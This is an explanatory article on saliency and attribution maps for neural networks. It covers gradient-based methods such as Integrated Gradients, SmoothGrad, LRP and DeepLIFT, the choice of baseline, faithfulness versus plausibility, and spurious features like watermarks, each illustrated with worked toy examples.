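# Attention Maps and Gradient-Based Saliency Maps in Neural Networks

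## What is a saliency map meant to say about a prediction?

A saliency map scores each part of one input by its relevance to one output of a neural network, and shows the scores as a picture or marked-up text. A network that labels photographs may contain millions of internal numbers, hardly any of which mean anything to a reader, so the map colours areas of the photograph instead. Gradient-based saliency maps are calculated from how the output responds to small changes in the input. Attention maps are made from the weights with which a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, draws on one piece of its input while processing another. Engineers and researchers use both kinds to check whether a network reaches the right answer for an acceptable reason.

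In an older use of the term, from vision science, a saliency map models human gaze. Laurent Itti and Christof Koch developed well-known models that use contrasts of colour, brightness and orientation to predict where in a scene people will look first. These maps don't involve a classifier, and researchers test them against recordings of eye movements. A saliency map of a network's prediction does not model gaze, and a region that everyone looks at may have no bearing on the prediction.

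### From photograph to class score

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) uses the example of a photograph of a boat. A computer represents the photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The network passes these numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear rule to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights using many labelled examples. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one photograph to another.

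The last layer computes one number for each class, called the class score or logit. A network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, computes 1,000 scores. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction, in this case "boat". Saliency methods often start from the score rather than the probability, since the probability of a class can go up merely because the scores of other classes go down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on gradient maps for deep image classifiers, gives this reason when describing a companion technique.

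The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when an input number changes by a tiny amount. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the boat score is 5.00 and brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises it to 5.03. The gradient for that pixel is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. If the score had dropped to 4.98 instead, the gradient would be −2. More precisely, the gradient is the value this ratio approaches as the change shrinks towards zero, so it holds for this photograph and ones very close to it. Brightening the pixel by a whole unit may not add 3 to the score. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, works backwards from the score through the layers and computes the gradient for every pixel in one pass, so there is no need to brighten the pixels one at a time.

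### What the map contains

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the general task as assigning a number, called an attribution, to each part of an input. Given a trained model f and an input x with d parts, a method returns d attributions, a₁ to a_d, which measure the relevance of each part to the prediction f(x). The parts may be pixels, single colour channels, square patches or words.

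A saliency map is an instance-level explanation, meaning that it concerns one input and one chosen class rather than the model's behaviour in general. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of an octopus that a standard network labelled "eel" with a probability of 70%. The chapter's maps are for "eel" because the network predicted that class, and the same photograph would yield a different map for "octopus". In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), maps for the class "ship" marked the wheelhouse as the most relevant part of some ships and the sails or the bow as the most relevant part of others, so no single map describes how the network recognises ships.

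Even for a given image and class, a saliency map could answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" Fur texture may separate the two breeds but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. The paper finds no consensus in the field on which question a saliency map should answer.

Software usually draws the numbers as a heatmap over the image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes signed maps, in which red marks parts that contribute positively to the chosen output and blue marks parts that suppress it. Simonyan and colleagues instead took the absolute value of the gradient and, for colour photographs, kept only the largest of each pixel's three values. Pixels with gradients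 of 2 and −2 then look equally bright on the map, although brightening the first in the photograph raises the boat score and brightening the second lowers it. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value maps out of their comparison for this reason.

Most software also rescales a map before drawing it, often so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest 1. This hides how large the original values were. For example, if one map of three patches has the values 0, 4 and 8 and another has 0, 0.04 and 0.08, both become 0, 0.5 and 1 and look identical, though the attributions in the first are a hundred times those in the second. Readers can therefore use the colours to compare parts of one map, but they can compare maps of different photographs or classes only if the maps share a scale.

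### Three questions behind "which parts mattered?"

*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, notes that the literature treats attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. This is unfortunate, because the terms cover at least three different questions.

A saliency map can show sensitivity, meaning how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The gradient measures this directly. Simonyan and colleagues interpret pixels with large gradients as those that need to change least to affect the class score most. Montavon and colleagues point out that this addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not the more basic question of what makes it a car. In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), yellow flowers partly hide a rooster, and the classifier correctly outputs "rooster". A sensitivity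 map marks the flowers, even though they are not evidence for a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the score.

A saliency map can show **contribution**, the share of the score that each part supplied. Ancona and colleagues use the model C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where C is the capital that two investments x₁ and x₂ will yield in ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10. Suppose, using made-up amounts, that x₁ is 1,000 and x₂ is 50. Then x₁ supplies 1.05 × 1,000 = 1,050 of the final capital, and x₂ supplies only 10 × 50 = 500. These products show how much of the capital came from each investment, while the gradients show how much an extra dollar in each would add.

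Measuring an input's contribution to a network's output requires a baseline, which is a reference input, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of information. Some methods guarantee completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. Molnar warns that the choice of baseline can alter the map considerably. Contribution and sensitivity differ most when the network saturates. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then goes flat. On the flat stretch the gradient is zero, yet the input is responsible for the whole output.

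**Informativeness.** A saliency map may be meant to show which parts of the input carry information about the true label, which is a question about the data as well as the model. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) construct a case with two inputs. The first is the quantity to predict plus a disturbance, x₁ = y + ε, and the second is the disturbance alone, x₂ = ε. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which gives exactly y. It puts a weight of −1 on x₂, even though x₂ contains no information about y. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such an input a suppressor variable and give a medical example. A disease may be associated with blood pressure but not with age. Because blood pressure normally depends on age, a good model needs the patient's age to correct for it.

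Haufe and colleagues report that the plain gradient and a range of other popular attribution methods give suppressors a non-zero score. In one sense they should, since age enters the calculation and a map without it would misdescribe the model. The objection is to what readers conclude from the score, because a doctor who sees age marked as important will naturally take it for a sign of the disease. Suppressors also complicate the everyday notion of a model "using" an input, since the model x₁ − x₂ always subtracts x₂, yet its output contains no trace of x₂.

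(The words "local" and "global" are a trap in this literature. Ancona and colleagues use them for sensitivity and contribution, while Haufe and colleagues, like many others, use them for explanations of single predictions and of whole models.)

### A watermark on a horse photograph

The best-known case in which the three answers differ comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who examined classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a deep neural network, and it recognised horses with excellent accuracy. For certain horse photographs, however, its heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horses in that collection. Cutting the tag out markedly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting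 one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

Such a tag is a spurious feature, a part of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. A toy example with made-up numbers shows how the three questions differ. Suppose a classifier reduces each photograph to three numbers: the strength of horse-like outlines m, the brightness of the light b, which inflates m, and the legibility of the tag t. The horse score is m − b + 3·min(t, 1), so making the tag more legible adds nothing once t reaches 1. For a photograph with m = 3, b = 1 and t = 2, the score is 3 − 1 + 3 = 5.

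| Part | Sensitivity (gradient) | Contribution (baseline: all zero) | Information about "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines, m = 3 | +1 | +3 | Yes |
| Light, b = 1 | −1 | −1 | None, if the sun shines on horses and cars alike |
| Tag, t = 2 | 0 | +3 | Only in photographs collected like the training data |

Both maps mark the light, but they treat the tag differently. The gradient map leaves it blank, although the tag contributes as much to the score as the horse does. The contribution map gives the tag +3, the same value it gives the outlines, so a person has to know that a tag is not part of a horse.

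The deep neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested on the same photographs did not have this fault. Its heatmap centred on the horse and rider, and its decision barely changed when the tag was removed. However, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports high relevance for the horse watermark in a VGG16, a widely used image network, trained on the same collection. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found that popular networks trained on ImageNet depend on Chinese-character watermarks for "carton", as earlier work had reported, and on spurious correlations for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". A modest share of marked images may be enough to create such a dependence. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 training photographs for "granny smith" apples, and its classifier had learned to associate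 text with the class.

### Covering parts and running the model again

Perturbation methods create saliency maps by removing, covering or altering parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Occlusion slides a grey patch across the image and assigns each position the drop in score that the patch causes there. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results, using its weights as attributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to estimate the average effect of adding a part across many combinations of the other parts.

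These methods don't need access to activations or gradients, which helps when a company offers only its model's outputs. But they are slow, because testing each pixel of a 224 by 224 image separately takes 50,176 runs, while a gradient takes one forward and one backward run. Ancona and colleagues cite a perturbation method that can take hours for a single image. They also show that the result depends on how much of the image is covered at a time. In their example, only larger patches produced a map centred on the main subject. Wang and colleagues observe that a drop in the score is ambiguous, because it may come from losing an important part of the image or from the disturbance that covering introduces.

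### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility and faithfulness are easily confused when judging a saliency map. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that the parts it marks match what the output depends on. For the Fisher vector classifier, a heatmap highlighting the horse would have been plausible but unfaithful. The actual heatmap highlighted a line of text in the corner, which looked absurd, but cutting and pasting the text confirmed that the classifier relied on it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case when decisions carry legal consequences, since it gives nobody a reason to look further.

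Researchers can easily assess a map's plausibility by showing it to people, but they can't test its faithfulness directly because they have no correct map to compare it with. Molnar's chapter shows a photograph of ramen that a network correctly labels "soup bowl". One method marks some of the ingredients and the area around the chopsticks, while another marks the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have relied on either set of regions. Researchers therefore use indirect measures of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

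Even a perfect test of faithfulness would not measure informativeness. Haufe and colleagues point out that removing a suppressor, such as the patient's age, makes the model's predictions worse, so a map that highlights it passes the usual removal test for faithfulness. The map may describe the model correctly but still mislead a reader about the disease.

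## How does a gradient become a map over pixels or words?

The simplest gradient-based map is the gradient itself, with one number for each value in the input. Most later methods set out to repair a fault in it, and a made-up function of two inputs is enough to show what each repair changes:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.2·x₂

The first input, x₁, raises the score until x₁ reaches 1 and has no effect after that. The second input, x₂, always adds 0.2 per unit. At the input (2, 1) the score is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, and most people would attribute 1 to x₁ and 0.2 to x₂.

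### The plain gradient

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient to explain single predictions, before deep networks became the dominant method for image recognition. For a two-class classifier, let p(x) be the probability that input x belongs to the positive class. Their explanation vector at an input x₀ is the gradient ∇p(x₀), which has one entry for each feature.

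They tried this on measurements of 150 iris flowers, with a classifier that separated *Iris versicolor* from two other species. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no gradient, so they fitted a smooth function to its outputs and took the gradient of that function. The vectors showed that *Iris setosa* differs from *versicolor* in having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* in having larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have put petal size near the top but hidden that the two species differ from *versicolor* in opposite directions.

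Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers, using the class score S in place of the probability. In a linear model the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to a given photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient w therefore acts as the weights for this photograph only. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The network had learned only from class labels, not object locations. Its error rate was 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry. This suggests that the gradient carries information about where an object is, although a network may also depend on things outside the object.

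The sign of a pixel's gradient is harder to use than its size. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball classifier. A dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients, and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, though the pixels are evidence for "ball" in both cases. They found absolute values clearer for ImageNet photographs, but signed values suited the handwritten digits they used, which were always white on black.

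For the toy function, the gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 0.2). The first input supplied most of the score, but it is missing from the map because it has saturated. Baehrens and colleagues had already noted that their vector becomes zero where the probability is flat. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe the same problem in the gates of recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences. These gates have almost no gradient when their input is very high or very low, which may be when they matter most.

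### Gradient times input

The first repair multiplies each gradient by the value of its input:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the present input stays the same all the way to zero. A linear model has a constant slope, so the product is exactly the input's contribution, as in the example of the two investments.

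Multiplying the gradient by the input was first proposed as a way to make maps sharper, according to Ancona and colleagues, and it does. But some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. Smilkov and colleagues note that an edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Black pixels usually have the value 0, so their attribution is also 0, however the network uses them. The map will then never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network correctly recognises the ball.

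Multiplying the gradient by the input also doesn't fix saturation. In the toy function it gives (2 × 0, 1 × 0.2) = (0, 0.2), the same as the plain gradient. Setting x₁ to zero would lower the score by 1, but the estimated change is zero because it is extrapolated from the flat slope at x₁ = 2.

Another fault is that an input's attribution can jump when a neuron switches on. Most image networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU that outputs max(0, x − 10). Just below x = 10, the input's attribution is 0. At x = 10.01, the input's attribution is 10.01 and the constant's is −10, although the output has risen only to 0.01.

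### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, avoids both faults by looking at more than one slope. It starts from a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the input x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

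Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the toy function, the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). The gradient for x₁ is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The gradient for x₂ is 0.2 everywhere, so the attribution is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The map is (1, 0.2), which matches the intuitive answer.

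The two numbers add up to 1.2, which is f(2, 1) − f(0, 0). This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in the function, however much the slope varies along the way. Completeness rules out the simplest form of the saturation fault, because if only one input changes the output, that input must be credited with the whole change.

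Software can't compute the integral exactly for a real network, so it averages the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line. With m = 5, the toy function's first input takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients at those points are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so x₁'s attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 1. The attributions then sum to 1.0 instead of 1.2. With m = 25 they sum to 1.16. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. It recommends comparing the sum with the difference between the two scores and adding steps if they disagree. This comparison tests how accurately the integral was approximated, but not whether the attributions explain the network's output well.

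The case for the method rests on axioms, properties that any attribution method arguably ought to have. The paper turned to axioms because experiments could not separate a bad map from a bad model, or from the damage done by altering the input. Apart from completeness, they are:

- *Sensitivity(a)*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this axiom at the toy input (2, 0) with baseline (0, 0). The name is confusing, since the axiom concerns contribution and not the effect of small changes.
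- *Sensitivity(b)*, or *dummy*: a feature on which the function does not depend has an attribution of zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that produce the same output for every possible input have the same attributions, however they compute it.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble, in which several models vote.
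- *Symmetry*: if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, their attributions are equal.

Averaging gradients along a path other than the straight line from the baseline to the input gives another *path method*, often with different attributions. In 2004, in work on how to divide the cost of a shared project, Eric Friedman proved that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* adds that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry.

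Averaging over several paths can give a different attribution from Integrated Gradients, which uses one straight path. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), if x₂ changes first, the output stays at 0 until x₁ changes, so x₁ gets the whole output of 1. If x₁ changes first, x₂ gets all of it. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each input 0.5, whereas Integrated Gradients gives everything to x₁ because x₁ determines the minimum along the whole straight path. Both methods satisfy every axiom on the list, and according to the paper, preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective, so the axioms exclude many methods but do not determine a single correct map.

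The maps have nonetheless exposed faults in networks. In one network that predicted the activity of molecules, Integrated Gradients gave identical attributions to atoms bonded to quite different neighbours. This looked wrong, and when researchers investigated, they found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### What the baseline decides

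The axioms don't specify the baseline, and changing it can change the map. If the baseline for the toy function is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), x₁ goes from 1 to 2, where the function is flat in x₁, so its attribution is 0. The map becomes (0, 0.2), which still satisfies completeness because f(2, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. This map divides the difference between 1.2 and 1 among the inputs, while the first divided the difference between 1.2 and 0. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

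*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself. The baseline should also contain no signal. If it were a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly until the network's score for "elephant" was zero, the map for "elephant" would contain traces of the microscope. For many image networks, a black image and an image of random noise both meet these conditions, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

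With a black baseline, however, the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is zero wherever the photograph is also black, so the black ball still doesn't appear in the map. A white baseline would reveal the ball but hide white objects. In other fields, choosing a baseline requires knowledge of the data. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues obtained sensible results using the average frequencies of the four bases as the baseline, and also by using shuffled copies of each sequence as baselines and averaging the results.

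Averaging over many baselines makes the map less dependent on any one of them. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients maps in this way. The attributions then add up to the score minus the average score of the baselines. For the toy function with baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0), the average map is (0.5, 0.2). It sums to 0.7, which is the score of 1.2 minus the average baseline score of 0.5. The user still has to choose which inputs to use as baselines.

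### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of real photographs have another fault, which a function of two inputs cannot show. Bright pixels lie scattered over the picture, many of them on parts that look irrelevant. A few may have far larger gradients than the rest, so that without a cap on the extreme values the map comes out almost entirely black. (Smilkov and colleagues found a cap at the 99th percentile sufficient.)

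A likely cause is that a ReLU network is made up of an enormous number of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border with the next, where a neuron switches on or off. A tiny change to the image can cross many borders. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a very small amount of random noise to an image and recorded the gradient for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The images all looked the same to a person and the network classified every one correctly, but the gradients varied widely, which makes them a poor measure of a pixel's importance.

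They offer this as a conjecture and leave open the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to how the network decides. But the noise affects more than the map's appearance. When Ancona and colleagues compared several gradient-based methods in 2017, all of them predicted poorly whether parts of an image raised or lowered the score of Inception V3, a large image network.

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one point with an average over the neighbourhood. It makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a map M for each copy and averages the maps:

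M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

For the toy function with σ = 1, the gradient for x₁ is 1 whenever the noise pushes x₁ below 1. This happens in about 16% of draws, so SmoothGrad gives x₁ about 0.16 and x₂ 0.2, which still ranks x₂ first. The average picks up the slope for x₁ again, but the value depends on σ. It would be 0.02 with σ = 0.5 and 0.31 with σ = 2. The map also doesn't satisfy completeness. SmoothGrad measures sensitivity over a wider area, so users who want contributions need a different method or a combination. The same averaging works with Integrated Gradients or any other gradient-based map.

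For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range between an image's lowest and highest values, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. They compared maps by eye on 200 randomly chosen images, and SmoothGrad's looked more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Because the comparison was visual, it supports the plausibility of the maps more than their faithfulness.

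*AdaptGrad* (2024) observes that adding noise also gives many of the copies values that no real image could have. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.2 pushes a pixel of brightness 0.95 above 1 in about 40% of draws. The network's gradients at such points may not resemble those for real images, but they are still included in the average. *AdaptGrad* estimates that they contribute up to 12.62% of almost every SmoothGrad map, and proposes adapting the sampling to the valid range.

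### Changing what passes backwards through a ReLU

Another family of methods alters backpropagation instead of the input. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced the first of these, deconvolution, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to show which input patterns excite a given feature map, the grid of activations that one convolutional filter produces across an image. Deconvolution keeps the chosen activation, sets the others in its layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse. To reverse max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, it puts the signal back at that value's recorded position.

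Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is almost the same as computing a gradient. The two differ at the ReLUs, where backpropagation blocks the signal if the neuron was inactive in the forward pass, while deconvolution blocks the signal if it is negative, regardless of the forward pass.

Deconvolution works poorly in a network without max-pooling, because there are no recorded positions for it to use. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built such a network from convolutional layers alone and devised guided backpropagation to visualise it. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. The table shows what each rule lets through, using made-up values for the neuron's input and the signal from the layer above.

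| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discarding negative signals produces clean pictures, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it can hide inputs that count against the class. It can also hide inputs that support the class. For example, a network could compute the first term of the toy function as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁). At x₁ = 0.5 the term's gradient is 1, but the signal that reaches the ReLU on the backward pass is −1, so deconvolution and guided backpropagation both block it and give x₁ a score of zero.

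If the network computed the same term as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − 1), part of the signal would reach x₁ directly, and both methods would assign x₁ a value of 1. The two versions produce the same output for every input, so the maps differ only because the networks compute the term differently.

Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation made the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but that it tended to fail on images with uniform backgrounds and was poor at distinguishing two objects in the same image. It also failed later tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

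A more recent rule, Rectified Gradient, is based on the idea that irrelevant parts of an image also activate neurons, which then pass gradients back. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies each neuron's activation by the signal arriving from the layer above and passes the signal back only if the product exceeds a threshold. The user sets the threshold as a percentile within each layer, which controls how sparse the map is.

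### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide a prediction among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the class score and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the input. In the ε-rule, one of several, neuron i receives from each neuron j above it a share proportional to what it supplied:

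Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ ± ε) ] · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢ·wᵢⱼ

Here R is a neuron's relevance, xᵢ is its activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j, and bⱼ is the constant (bias) that neuron j adds. The small number ε has the same sign as the sum and keeps the denominator away from zero. For example, suppose neuron j has a relevance of 6 and no bias, and two neurons below it contribute 4 and −1 to its input, a total of 3. Ignoring ε, they receive relevances of 4/3 × 6 = 8 and −1/3 × 6 = −2, which add up to 6. Relevance is conserved from layer to layer, except for what the biases and ε absorb.

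Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP's ε-rule, though defined without gradients, gives the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope f′(z) of each non-linearity f. For a ReLU, both the ratio and the slope are 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network whose only non-linearities are ReLUs, the ε-rule therefore reduces to gradient times input and likewise assigns no relevance to an input whose effect has saturated. In the toy network with 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁), the ReLU outputs 0 at x₁ = 2 and so receives no relevance. The map is (0, 0.2), and the remaining 1.0 of the score goes to the constant.

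With other non-linearities, the ratio can be far from the true slope. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, equals 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that with such functions, relevance concentrated on a few inputs and the maps became meaningless.

People often combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, used the ε-rule for the top fully connected layer and an αβ-rule, which weights positive and negative contributions separately, for the convolutional layers. The equivalence with gradient times input doesn't cover such combinations, and attention layers in transformers need further rules.

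### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, also sends numbers back layer by layer, but it works with differences from a baseline, which they call the reference. A first forward pass on the baseline records every neuron's activation, and a second pass does the same for the actual input. For each non-linearity, the Rescale rule then divides the change in output by the change in input:

m = Δoutput / Δinput

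This ratio, called the multiplier, replaces the gradient. The method multiplies it by the weights along each path through the network, adds up the products from all paths, and multiplies the total by the change in the input.

In the toy network, the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 at the baseline (0, 0) to −1 at the input (2, 1), and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore −1/−2 = 0.5, even though the gradient at the input is zero. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so their product is 1 and x₁ receives 0.5 × 2 = 1. The result is (1, 0.2), the same as Integrated Gradients but with much less computation.

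Covering one input at a time fails in a related case, where either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. Shrikumar and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). Either input alone brings the output to 1, so removing one changes nothing, and both occlusion and the gradient give each input a score of 0. DeepLIFT gives each 0.5. Its Rescale rule does less well on min(x₁, x₂), where it assigns everything to the smaller input, as Integrated Gradients does. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately to bring out the dependence on both inputs.

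Ancona and colleagues also state that DeepLIFT and LRP coincide when the baseline is all zeros, the network has no biases, and every non-linearity outputs 0 for an input of 0. If the non-linearities are also ReLUs, DeepLIFT too reduces to gradient times input. The two methods differ when the network has biases, as the toy network does and real networks usually do.

DeepLIFT averages the slope at each neuron separately, whereas Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. In the 2017 comparison, the two methods usually gave very similar results. They differed in networks that multiply activations together, such as gated recurrent networks, where DeepLIFT's attributions no longer added up to the right total.

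The shortcut also costs DeepLIFT implementation invariance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* constructs two networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, f and g both output 1. The Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the objection for DeepLIFT and LRP, and counts SmoothGrad among the methods that pass. Whether LRP passes depends on the version. In a ReLU network, the ε-rule with biases in the denominator equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function. It is also debatable whether the axiom is worth having, since someone who wants to know how a network computes its output, rather than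 what it computes, might want the wiring to affect the answer.

### What the methods cost

The table lists how many backward passes each method needs to explain one class score, and its result for the toy function at (2, 1). Where that result depends on how the network implements the function, the entry assumes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁).

| Method | Backward passes | Attributions of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
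| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 and 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 and 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 20 to 300 | 1 and 0.2 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | about 50 | 0.16 and 0.2 |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 and 0.2 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1 | 0 and 0.2 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline (0, 0) | 1, after an extra forward pass | 1 and 0.2 |

Combining methods multiplies the number of backward passes. SmoothGrad with 50 samples on top of Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 2,500, still far fewer than the runs needed to cover every pixel of a small image in turn. Averaging over several baselines multiplies the number again. The ε-rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule don't need special software. In the formulation by Ancona and colleagues, a programmer can replace the slope of each non-linearity with the appropriate ratio and then run ordinary backpropagation.

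### From pixels to words

A gradient can be computed directly with respect to a pixel because a pixel is already a number. Text has to be converted into numbers first, so a language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The backward pass computes a gradient for every number in the embeddings and stops there. A map needs one value per word, so the software has to combine each word's gradients into a single value.

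Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT give each number in a word's embedding its own attribution, and the word's attribution is their sum. Suppose a word has the embedding (0.5, −1, 2) and the gradient is (2, 1, 0.5). For gradient times input, the products are 1, −1 and 1, so the word's attribution is 1. Adding within words leaves the overall total unchanged, so a complete method stays complete. Summing the plain gradient would mean little, because the individual numbers in an embedding have no common direction. People commonly use the length of the gradient vector instead, which here is √(2² + 1² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.3. The length shows how strongly the output reacts to changes in the embedding, but not whether the word counts for or against the prediction.

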